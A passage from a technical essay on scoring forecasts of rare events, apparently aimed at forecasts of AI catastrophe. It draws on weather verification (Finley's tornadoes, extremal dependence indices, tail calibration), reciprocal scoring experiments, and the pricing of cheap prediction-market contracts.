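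MacKay gives another proper score, designed for forecasters of earthquakes and eruptions. The forecaster scores 1 − p if the event doesn't happen and 1 − p + ln p if it does. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers her score by almost 0.1 whether or not the earthquake comes, but if it comes, the ln p term subtracts 2.3 instead of 13.8. For small probabilities this is almost the same as the log score, with an excess of 0.0140 for the rival who says 0.1%. Its advantage is that forecasters can easily see how much a false alarm lowers their score.

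### Coin-flips and rare events in one average

Most contests mix rare events with much likelier ones and publish one average, which hides skill on the rare ones, as the hundred-question example showed. Under the Brier score, saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% has the same excess score as saying 50.9% about a fair coin. A forecaster could make the first mistake on every rare question and recover the whole loss by being slightly more accurate on questions near 50%. Under the log score, the same mistake is equivalent to saying 58% about a fair coin, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

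ForecastBench-Sim gives a general limit for rare events. If the true probability and the forecast are both at most 5%, the excess Brier score can't exceed 0.0025, the same as for a 55% forecast on a fair coin. The benchmark therefore scores its rare events separately, in excess bits.

Raw averages are also misleading because a contest with more rare events produces better scores for everyone. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 on coin-flips and 0.0099 on 1% events. MacKay warns that dividing each forecaster's score by that of someone who always gives the base rate can make the result improper when both are scored on the same events. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events have different frequencies. Organisers can compare people who answered the same questions, and they can report scores on rare questions separately.

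Evaluators should also score low-probability questions with a proper scoring rule instead of a calibration table. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. Her calibration looks worse, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. But her total log score, where lower is better, is 3.2, and the first forecaster's is 5.6. If an outsider had won, she would have scored 6.3, slightly worse than the first forecaster.

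### Questions about AI catastrophe

Organisers could score forecasters on smaller AI harms. If the true probability of each event were 10%, they would need about a hundred independent questions to separate a forecaster who knew this from one who said 1%. Separating 1% from 0.1% would take about a thousand, and several times more if the same few AI models or companies caused many of the outcomes. Writing that many questions would be a lot of work, but seismologists score forecasts for more map cells than that in a single experiment.

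Each headline question has only one outcome. LEAP's experts gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance, and the AI models behind AIRO gave it 6%. Telling these forecasts apart by log score at two standard errors would take about 290 independent worlds if the experts are right and 410 if the models are. In our one world, no catastrophe by 2050 would favour the experts by odds of only 0.98 to 0.94, or 1.04 to 1, while a catastrophe would favour the models by 3 to 1. Splitting the question into yearly ones doesn't help, because separating a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% would take about 1,070 years.

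Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so the evidence can only favour the lower forecast. The XPT's superforecasters gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 0.38% chance and its experts gave it 3%. If humanity survives, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1.

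## How weather science scores forecasts of extreme events

Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions of rare disasters against what happened, and they have argued about how to score them since 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. He said whether conditions in each district would favour a tornado over the next 8 or 16 hours. These were his results from March to May.

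| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

John Finley's tornado forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, *The Finley Affair*, 1996).

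Two other numbers from the table are more informative. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, or 55%. The false alarm rate is the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one, 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Most warnings can be wrong even when the false alarm rate is low. Tornado-free occasions were 54 times as common as tornadoes, so 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong.

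An odds ratio is easy to confuse with the odds that a forecast is correct. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives an odds ratio of 45 and explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. The odds of a hit were actually 28 to 72. The odds ratio means that the odds of a tornado were 45 times higher when Finley forecast one than when he didn't.

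Gilbert proposed a score that removes lucky hits. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 1.8 hits, so Gilbert subtracted these:

(hits − lucky hits) ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses − lucky hits) = 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.523. He imagined a forecaster who sometimes consults an infallible source and otherwise guesses, and his score estimates the fraction of the time she consults it. Someone who always says "no tornado" gets zero under both scores.

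These figures depend on how completely tornadoes were reported. Murphy notes that Finley had a little over 800 reporting stations, too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Why most scores fade as events become rarer

Gilbert's and Peirce's scores both shrink towards zero for practically every forecaster as events become rarer. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) warn in *The extreme dependency score* that this creates a false impression that nobody can forecast rare events with any skill.

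They show the effect with 6,266 British Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. When they raise the amount of rain that counts as an event, the hit rate falls towards zero, because a hit requires the forecast to be extreme on the same occasions as the rain. They know of no weather forecasting system that has kept its hit rate steady as events became rarer.

A skilled forecaster's hit rate does fall more slowly than a guesser's. If a guesser forecasts an event as often as it happens, her hit rate equals the base rate, so it falls tenfold whenever the event becomes ten times rarer. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, built a score from this difference in speed. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the extremal dependence index is

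EDI = (ln F − ln H) ÷ (ln F + ln H)

The index is 1 for perfect forecasts, about 0 for random ones and negative for forecasts worse than random. The table shows results for a hypothetical forecaster who predicts each event as often as it happens, and whose hit rate falls by 37% each time the event becomes ten times rarer.

| How often the event happens | Hit rate | Correct forecasts | Gilbert's score | Peirce's score | EDI |
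|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 92.6% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 98.8% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 99.85% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One in a million | 6% | 99.9998% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 |

The share of correct forecasts rises towards 100% and the two older scores fall towards zero, although the forecaster's method has not changed. The index levels off at two-thirds. The Scottish rain forecasts level off near the same value on an earlier version of the index, which used the base rate in place of the false alarm rate. Ferro and Stephenson replaced that version because a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting the event every time. Its value also depended on how often the event occurred. With a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it fell from 0.59 to 0.34 when the event went from 10% of occasions to 30%, while the new index stayed at 0.67.

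Weather services have started using the new indices. *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index* (Hitchens and Brooks, 2014) evaluated US severe storm outlooks, the modern counterpart of Finley's forecasts, with a variant that treats events and non-events alike. At a European conference in September 2026, staff of the Croatian weather service asked whether the Extremal Dependence Index is also useful for common events (Odak, Perić and Lozuk, *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*).

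The index works only for yes-or-no forecasts, so a forecaster who gives probabilities must first choose a threshold above which a forecast counts as a yes. Ferro and Stephenson also recommend adjusting that threshold until she forecasts the event as often as it happens, and separately reporting how far off her original frequency was. Without this adjustment, Finley's index is 0.72, but he forecast 100 tornadoes when 51 occurred. Making the adjustment would require knowing which 51 of his 100 warnings he was surest about.

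When there are few events, a single hit or miss can also change the index a lot. Suppose a forecaster has a false alarm rate of 0.1% and only three events have happened. Her index is −1 if she predicted none, 0.73 if she predicted one, 0.89 for two and 1 for all three. If no event has happened, the hit rate is zero divided by zero, so the index is undefined.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Most people check a forecast only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that this way of judging forecasts is unfair because, if only disasters count, the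 best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

They demonstrate it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knows everything knowable in advance, which accounts for a third of the variation. Another ignores this information and always forecasts the long-run distribution. An "extremist" has the same information as the first forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average scores over all outcomes and over the highest 5%. Lower scores are better.

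| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | Log score, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Same forecast every time | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes, but scores best when only extreme outcomes are counted. This reversal happens when outcomes are hard to predict. If the best forecaster can foresee almost everything, she scores best on the extremes too.

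The CRPS and the log score are both proper, but selecting the disasters afterwards destroys this property. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q*, and the organiser multiplies her score by *w* when the event happens. Her expected score is then the same, up to a constant, as that of someone who believes the event is more likely, and the report that minimizes it is

best report = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

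For a forecaster who believes 1%, the formula gives these reports.

| Weight on occasions when the event happens | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary scoring) | 1% |
| 10 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 50.3% |
| Only those occasions count | 100% |

If an organiser gives scores a hundred times more weight when a disaster happens, forecasters who believe the probability is 1% get the best expected score by saying about 50%. Over 1,000 questions with ten events, an honest forecaster who says 1% each time has an average log score of 0.056 (lower is better), compared with 2.28 for someone who always says 90%. On the ten events alone, the averages are 4.61 and 0.11, so the person who always says 90% looks far better.

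Selecting occasions by the forecast doesn't cause this problem, so an organiser can safely take every forecast above 20% and check how often the event followed.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Meteorologists still want to know who is better at forecasting extremes. The usual answer is to weight the thresholds, which the organiser can choose before anything happens. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives a weight to the Brier score at each threshold *z* before adding them up:

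twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² w(z) dz

F(z) is the forecast and *y* is the outcome, as in the ordinary CRPS. If the weight is 1 above 50 millimetres of rain and 0 below, only the part of the forecast about heavy rain affects the score. The score still includes dry days, so it penalizes false alarms.

Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of bringing 80 millimetres of rain, and otherwise less than 50 will fall. A forecaster who gives those odds scores 0.1² × 30 = 0.3 if the storm misses and 0.9² × 30 = 24.3 if it hits, for an average of 2.7, where lower is better. Someone who rules out heavy rain averages 3, and someone who is certain of 80 millimetres averages 27. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again ranks last under a threshold-weighted score, with 0.575 compared with 0.018 for the best forecaster. But the forecaster who says the same thing every time scores 0.019, almost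 as good as the best.

The weighting can also reveal differences that an ordinary average hides. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) cites a comparison in which meteorologists and automated forecasts predicted temperature equally well by ordinary squared error, but a weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at extremes.

Loveday and Hertneky compared an AI weather model with a physical one on heavy rain in the United States. The AI model, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learned from past weather and has grid cells about 25 kilometres across. US forecasters widely use the physical model, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), which simulates the atmosphere on a 3-kilometre grid. The comparison covered 973 daily runs from January 2022 to August 2024, checked against rain gauges. The weighted score counted only thresholds above each gauge's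 99th percentile for six-hour rainfall.

A detailed model that puts a storm ten kilometres from its true position is penalized twice, once for forecasting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain that did fall, while a coarse model that forecasts no storm is penalized once. To make the comparison fair, they treated all the grid values around a gauge as a set of equally likely forecasts, and used areas of roughly the same size for both models.

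| Comparison, up to 48 hours ahead | Ordinary CRPS | Weighted towards extreme rain |
|---|---|---|
| Single grid values | HRRR better on the first day, then mixed | GraphCast better throughout |
| Areas of similar size | HRRR better throughout | HRRR better only at short range |

With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better in only one case, six hours ahead over the larger areas. GraphCast's good results on extremes are surprising because it predicted heavy rain much less often than it fell. The choice of area changed which model scored better, so a claim that one model is better at extremes means little without the threshold, lead time and area.

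An organiser should also fix the threshold in advance. Taillardat and colleagues show that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can reverse as the threshold rises, so someone who sets it after seeing the results may be able to choose which forecaster wins.

The weighting also doesn't make a score more sensitive to tiny probabilities. The ordinary CRPS separated forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% for an AI disaster by only 0.2% when the disaster happened. Ignoring every threshold below a million deaths doesn't widen that gap, because each remaining threshold still contributes a Brier score. In simulations where one of two competing forecasts was the true distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that the plain log score identified the true forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did, and much better when the weights covered only the far tail. This fits a classic theorem in statistics,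 which shows that when two fully specified forecasts compete and one is true, the most powerful test compares how probable each made all the data. The difference between their total log scores measures this.

### What no proper score can guarantee

A forecast can have the wrong tail and still get a respectable score. Taillardat and colleagues give a formula for the expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) when both the truth and the forecast follow generalized Pareto curves. Suppose the true curve has a scale of 1 and a shape of 0.1. One forecaster halves both the scale and the shape, and another multiplies both by 1.63.

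| | Expected CRPS | Chance of a value above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | 0.58 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Scale and shape halved | 0.68 | 1 in a million |
| Scale and shape multiplied by 1.63 | 0.68 | 1 in 70 |

The two forecasters assign the extreme event probabilities that differ by a factor of 15,000, yet their scores tie. The log score does separate them, giving 1.20 to the forecast with the heavier tail and 1.41 to the one with the lighter tail, compared with 1.10 for the true distribution.

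Switching to the log score is only a partial solution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. They mix the true distribution with a tiny share of one that has a heavier tail. Far enough out, the heavier-tailed part contributes almost all the probability, so the mixture has the heavier tail however small the share. But the score hardly changes, because the mixture and the true distribution are almost identical where outcomes usually fall.

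Suppose losses have a tail with a shape of 0.5, and a forecaster puts 99.9% weight on the true distribution and 0.1% on one with the same scale and a shape of 1. Her forecast gives every outcome at least 99.9% of its true probability density, so her expected log score is worse by at most about 0.001 per question. But her probability of a loss exceeding a million times the scale is about 250 times too high, and the error grows for larger losses.

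The theorem requires that expected scores be finite, that the organiser accept any mixture of two acceptable forecasts, and that at least one acceptable forecast have a heavier tail than the truth. Under these conditions, forecasts with the wrong tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to that of the truth. Brehmer and Strokorb also proved that no score can reward people for honestly reporting the tail's shape, or the largest possible value, as a single number. Asking a fixed number of extra questions doesn't help, as long as the answers to those questions behave reasonably smoothly.

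Scoring is still useful despite the theorem. Under a strictly proper score, the truth still has the best expected result, and an organiser can reward honest reports of a high quantile or of the probability of passing a fixed threshold. LEAP's question about 800 million deaths concerns a threshold probability, so the obstacle there is the lack of outcomes. The theorem also doesn't apply when a hydrologist allows only generalized Pareto curves, because a mixture of two such curves isn't usually another one. She can estimate the shape, but the estimate depends on having chosen the right family.

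*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that two models with almost the same score may have very different tails.

### Checking the tail by itself

Because the average score can hide a bad tail, a forecaster can examine the tail directly. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) first proved that using several scoring rules at once doesn't get around Brehmer and Strokorb's result. They then defined tail calibration, which has two requirements for forecasts above a high threshold.

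One is whether values pass the threshold as often as forecast. The check is a ratio:

occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above the threshold ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of passing it

One check compares the number of outcomes that pass a threshold with the sum of the forecast probabilities of passing it. If the probabilities add up to 40 and 40 outcomes pass, the ratio is 1. A second check is whether the values that pass are as large as forecast. For each of these values, the forecaster's distribution gives the probability that a value above the threshold would be no larger than the one observed. Those probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If half of them are above 0.9, the forecaster expected extremes to be milder than they were.

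Forecasters need both checks. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster whose average probability of exceeding a threshold is exactly right for every threshold, but who chooses at random which days to call dangerous. When an extreme value occurs, it is usually far larger than her forecast for that day allowed for.

They tested the idea on one-day rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and observations. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a physical model, which together give zero probability to any amount above the wettest run. Two statistical corrections made the forecasts continuous, one using a logistic curve, which has a light tail, and the other using a curve from extreme value theory. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, so choosing by CRPS alone would have favored a forecast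 that severely understated the chance of heavy rain.

The method with the best tail calibration still failed a formal test of severity at 5 and 10 millimetres and narrowly failed one of occurrence at 15. Those tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often share a storm, so the tests probably overstate the evidence against the method. Every other method failed both tests decisively at 10 and 15 millimetres.

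A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rain every day would pass the tail calibration checks, just as they would pass ordinary calibration checks. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks separately for different weather conditions, which this forecaster would fail. A follow-up, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025), adds a penalty for poor tail calibration to the score used to train a forecast model.

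### What carries over to AI

Organisers of AI forecasts can already apply the lesson of the forecaster's dilemma, without any data. If an AI system causes 50 deaths next year, journalists will look for the people who predicted it. A better test would score everyone's forecasts made before the event, including those for years and kinds of harm in which nothing happened.

The occurrence ratio would also work for small AI harms. If a panel's probabilities for 300 different incidents add up to 6 and 15 of the incidents happen, its probabilities were almost certainly too low. If they were correct and the incidents were independent, 15 or more would happen about once in 700 tries. For quantities such as yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud, an organiser could use a threshold-weighted score, with the thresholds written down beforehand.

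Checking the severity of extremes is much harder because there are so few of them. About 0.5% of the European rain observations were above 15 millimetres, or roughly 400 cases in two years. If a panel forecast the yearly losses from AI in 50 countries, it would have 50 outcomes a year and could expect one above the 99.5th percentile every four years. Collecting 400 would take 1,600 years. The catastrophe itself has never happened, so neither the hit rate nor the extremal dependence index can be calculated.

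Meteorologists use simulation to make up for missing extremes. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, trained 29 copies of an AI weather model from scratch and designed a system that runs each copy from 256 slightly different starting states. This produces 7,424 possible versions of the weather from one day, enough to include events that an ordinary set of 50 or 100 would miss. They trust the rare cases partly because they could check the common ones. They tested a smaller version of the system on 2020, which they had kept out of the training data, and tested its forecasts of extremes on the summer of 2023, then the hottest on record. The same physics governs mild days and record heatwaves. An AI forecaster could simulate a society and produce any number of catastrophes, but would have far fewer ordinary outcomes to check the simulation against and no reason to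 assume that the same rules hold in a catastrophe.

Weather forecasters also have the advantage that their forecasts don't change the weather. Lerch and colleagues briefly mention an older "forecaster's dilemma" from marketing research, in which a prediction affects which products a company develops and so alters its own outcome. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are meant to have this kind of influence. If a government reads a 10% forecast and passes a law that prevents the disaster, the forecaster will score worse than a rival who said 0.1%. An organiser could ask for the probability with the law and without it, but could score only the answer that matches what the government did.

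## How to reward forecasts that may never be settled

Nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction. An organiser could pay out if humanity survives, but then forecasters earn the most by answering 0%, whatever they believe.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave most forecasters alive, so an organiser could in principle wait until 2100 and check whether one had happened. Suppose she promises each forecaster $1,000 × (1 − Brier score), payable then. Someone who believes the risk is 1% but carelessly writes 10% expects to lose $8.10. With interest at 4%, that loss is worth about 44 cents today, too little to persuade anyone to spend an afternoon on the question. Delay may also change how people forecast. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues cite Tetlock's earlier finding that people who wait a long time for feedback make bolder forecasts,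 driven more by their theories.

### Predicting the other group

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a prize that doesn't depend on the outcome. It works like this:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same question.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each group.
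4. She pays each forecaster according to how close his forecast came to the *other* group's median.

Forecasters who are scored on how well they predict another group's median get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. Each forecaster knows that the other group is carefully trying to work out the answer, so his best guess about its median should be his best guess about the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

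Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and winning a prize only if all three agree. Zero takes no effort, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, nobody gains by switching alone, and the same is true of the other two answers. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious modelling, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone who does it expects to reach the same number. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, since the sceptics and worriers in the 2023 experiment still disagreed widely after eight weeks of work.

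Forecasters could also cheat by coordinating with a friend in the other group, but organisers can make this harder by keeping membership anonymous. A forecaster with private information scores better by ignoring it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%.

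For rare events, the organiser also has to choose the right way to measure the distance between a forecast and the other group's median. Suppose she pays $1,000 × (1 − squared distance), the median is 0.001%, and a forecaster says 0.1%. His forecast is 100 times the median, but he loses only about a tenth of a cent. She would have to measure distance by ratio, for instance as the difference between the logarithms of the two forecasts.

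### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested whether people forecast as well under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring. In early June 2021, they recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including oil prices, Covid cases in India and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. In the ordinary-scoring group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal-scoring group, the same prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who themselves competed on accuracy. In the control group, the prizes would go to people drawn at random.

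The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average. More negative numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

| Group | Median time spent | Error of the 50% quantile | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 37 minutes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 41 minutes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the superforecasters' answers | 44 minutes | −0.52 | −0.51 |
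| Superforecasters | 135 minutes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates but slightly worse across all five quantiles, which include the 5% and 95% points that matter more to anyone interested in extremes. The experiment was also an easier test of the method than a question about extinction would be. Everyone could look up last week's oil price, and the superforecasters whose answers served as the target were themselves competing to predict the actual outcomes, whereas on extinction both groups would be predicting each other.

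The second experiment was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19, first with no new policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that each policy started immediately. Governments tend to order masks when deaths are already rising, so a forecaster asked only about "a year with a mask mandate" might predict more deaths even if she thinks masks save lives.

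The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020, but they underestimated the deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when almost 317,000 had died by the end of September. The agreement between the teams is therefore little evidence that the policy estimates were right. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found weak evidence for such orders, though Karger and colleagues point out that the one the teams ranked was stricter than most.

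In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with the disagreements about AI.

### When everyone knows the expected answer

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model of why people would report honestly. A forecaster wants to be close to the truth, with weight α, and close to the average of the others, with weight π, which grows with the prize. Her best report is

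report = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) ÷ (α + π)

In the model, each forecaster has only her own unbiased evidence. She has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than her own, so she reports what she believes.

This changes if everybody has also seen the same published figure. Suppose that figure is 10%, a forecaster's own research points to 2%, and she considers the two equally reliable. Her honest estimate is 6%. But she knows that the others have seen the 10% and haven't seen her research, so she expects their average to be above 6%. They reason the same way about her, which pulls everyone further towards 10%. If they all care four times as much about the prize as about the truth, she reports 8.7% in the model's equilibrium. As the prize grows, her report approaches 10%.

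AI forecasters now have many published figures to copy. Anyone trying to match a panel of superforecasters on extinction by 2100 can look up the XPT's 0.38% and skip the research. In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions, and that the method's logic breaks down if forecasters can find lazy shortcuts. They recommend "shadowing", or asking for both a direct forecast and a prediction of the other team's median on every long-range question. If organisers do the same on questions that settle in a year or two, they can measure how well predictions of other people's forecasts anticipate real events. Karger and colleagues expect these predictions to lose accuracy more slowly over time than direct forecasts, but that was a guess when they wrote it.

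### Why a market can overprice an unlikely event

Prediction markets pay people for being right, so it seems they don't need to guess what others think. A yes contract pays $1 if an event happens, and a no contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If yes trades at 5 cents, people usually read the price as a 5% probability.

Suppose the true chance of an event within a year is 0.5%, and yes costs 4.3 cents. A trader who notices the mistake can buy no for 95.7 cents and expect to receive 99.5 cents in a year, a return of 4%. If her bank also pays 4%, she gains nothing by correcting the price. The highest yes price that she has no reason to correct is

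1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 + bank rate − rate paid by the market)

where *p* is the true probability.

| Interest the market pays on positions | True chance 0.5% | True chance 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 cents | 3.9 cents |
| 3.5% | 1.0 cent | 0.5 cents |
| 4% | 0.5 cents | 0.01 cents |

When a market pays no interest on traders' stakes, events that differ fiftyfold in probability can trade at almost the same price. The effect grows with the time until contracts settle. A contract on an event with a 2% chance by 2050 could trade at up to 62 cents before anyone who could earn 4% a year in a bank account had a reason to bet against it.

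The two largest prediction markets have responded by paying interest. Kalshi introduced a rate of 4.05% on cash and open positions, arguing that customers would no longer have to choose between a trade and a savings account. It has since listed a variable rate of 3.50%. Polymarket pays 4% a year on certain markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate", and can change the rate at any time. The eligible markets include the 2028 US presidential election and changes of leadership in Russia and China, according to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions*.

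Paying interest on contracts can't make a market's price reflect the probability of extinction. A yes contract never pays its holder, so the only reason to buy one is to resell it. A no contract pays $1 in every future in which anyone is left to collect, like a bank deposit. If the market pays no interest and the bank rate stays at 4%, a one-year yes contract should trade at up to 3.8 cents whether the risk is 0.1% or 50%.

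### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Cheap contracts are overpriced even when the wait is short. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected 313,972 prices from Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025, all from the last ten days before a market closed. Interest at 4% over ten days comes to about a tenth of a cent on the dollar, so it explains little of the overpricing. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Small errors in probability cause large percentage losses on cheap contracts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average.

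Bürgi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people's average belief is slightly too close to 50%:

average belief = truth + 0.09 × (50% − truth)

For an event with a true chance of 0.1%, the average belief would be 4.6%. The formula has the same form as the pull towards equal shares in binned forecasts, with a weight of 9%. But Kalshi's prices move in whole cents from 1 to 99, so we can't tell from the data whether the pull is as strong for a one-in-a-million event.

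The bias appeared at every level of trading volume, though it seemed to weaken in 2025. Traders could profit from it by offering to buy the expensive side, but the average return was 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 33%. The median contract had only about $9,000 staked on it.

A larger study, *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), also found that people overpay for yes. It used 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders overbet yes in markets that mostly settle no, and that the people on the other side of these trades earned a surplus as a result. *Better To Bet on 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that in markets about a particular person or company, about 61% of purchases are bets on yes, but only about 32% of the markets settle that way. The surplus is better evidence of overpricing than these two percentages, since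 32 cents would be a fair price for yes in such markets. A reader who sees an AI disaster trading at 3 cents should therefore treat 3% as a loose upper limit on the probability that traders' information supports.

### Lowest forecasts and first prizes

Forecasting sites also limit how small a probability can be. Metaculus accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so someone who believes a risk is one in a million has to enter a number a thousand times higher. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow, which is too low to enter on Metaculus. With no assumption about progress, it is 0.3%, which is still below Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent, or 1%.

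The limit prevents the log score from giving infinite penalties. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site's "baseline score" rescales the log score so that, on a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% gets zero and a perfect forecast gets 100. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened.

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
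|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 |
| 1% | +98.6 | −564 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 |

Some Metaculus questions can settle early in only one direction. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time but no only in 2030. If the site averaged scores only up to the day of the landing, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole planned life of the question and gives zero for the days after an early resolution. Questions about whether an AI disaster will happen by a given date can also settle early only as yes, so an organiser who scored only the questions that had already settled would reward whoever gave the highest probabilities.

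Even a proper score stops being proper if the organiser pays only for first place. In a contest with 20 independent questions about events that each have a 1% chance, if every other entrant honestly says 1%, someone who says 0.1% on all of them wins outright if none of the events happens, which has an 82% chance. If a thousand entrants all say 0.1%, the incentive reverses. Someone who instead says 50% on one question wins if that event happens, a 1% chance, while matching everyone else would give her a one-in-a-thousand share of the prize. Neither entrant is reporting what she believes. Karger and colleagues' first experiment had a weaker version of this flaw, since only the best five people in groups of more than 400 won anything.

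Metaculus divides its prize money among forecasters instead. A forecaster's peer score on each question is 100 times the average difference between her log score and everyone else's. Her share of the pool is proportional to the square of her total peer score over the tournament, and she gets nothing if the total is negative. Squaring still encourages some gambling, because a certain total of 100 gives a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 50 or 150 gives an average square of 12,500. This incentive weakens with more independent questions, because skill adds up in proportion to the number of questions and luck only in proportion to its square root. Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and typically changes the weight of highly correlated ones. A tournament on AI catastrophe would have few questions, many of them dependent on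 the same events.

### Questions that settle sooner

Organisers can avoid most of these problems by asking about a smaller event, which may happen while the forecasters are still interested. The best current example is LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050.

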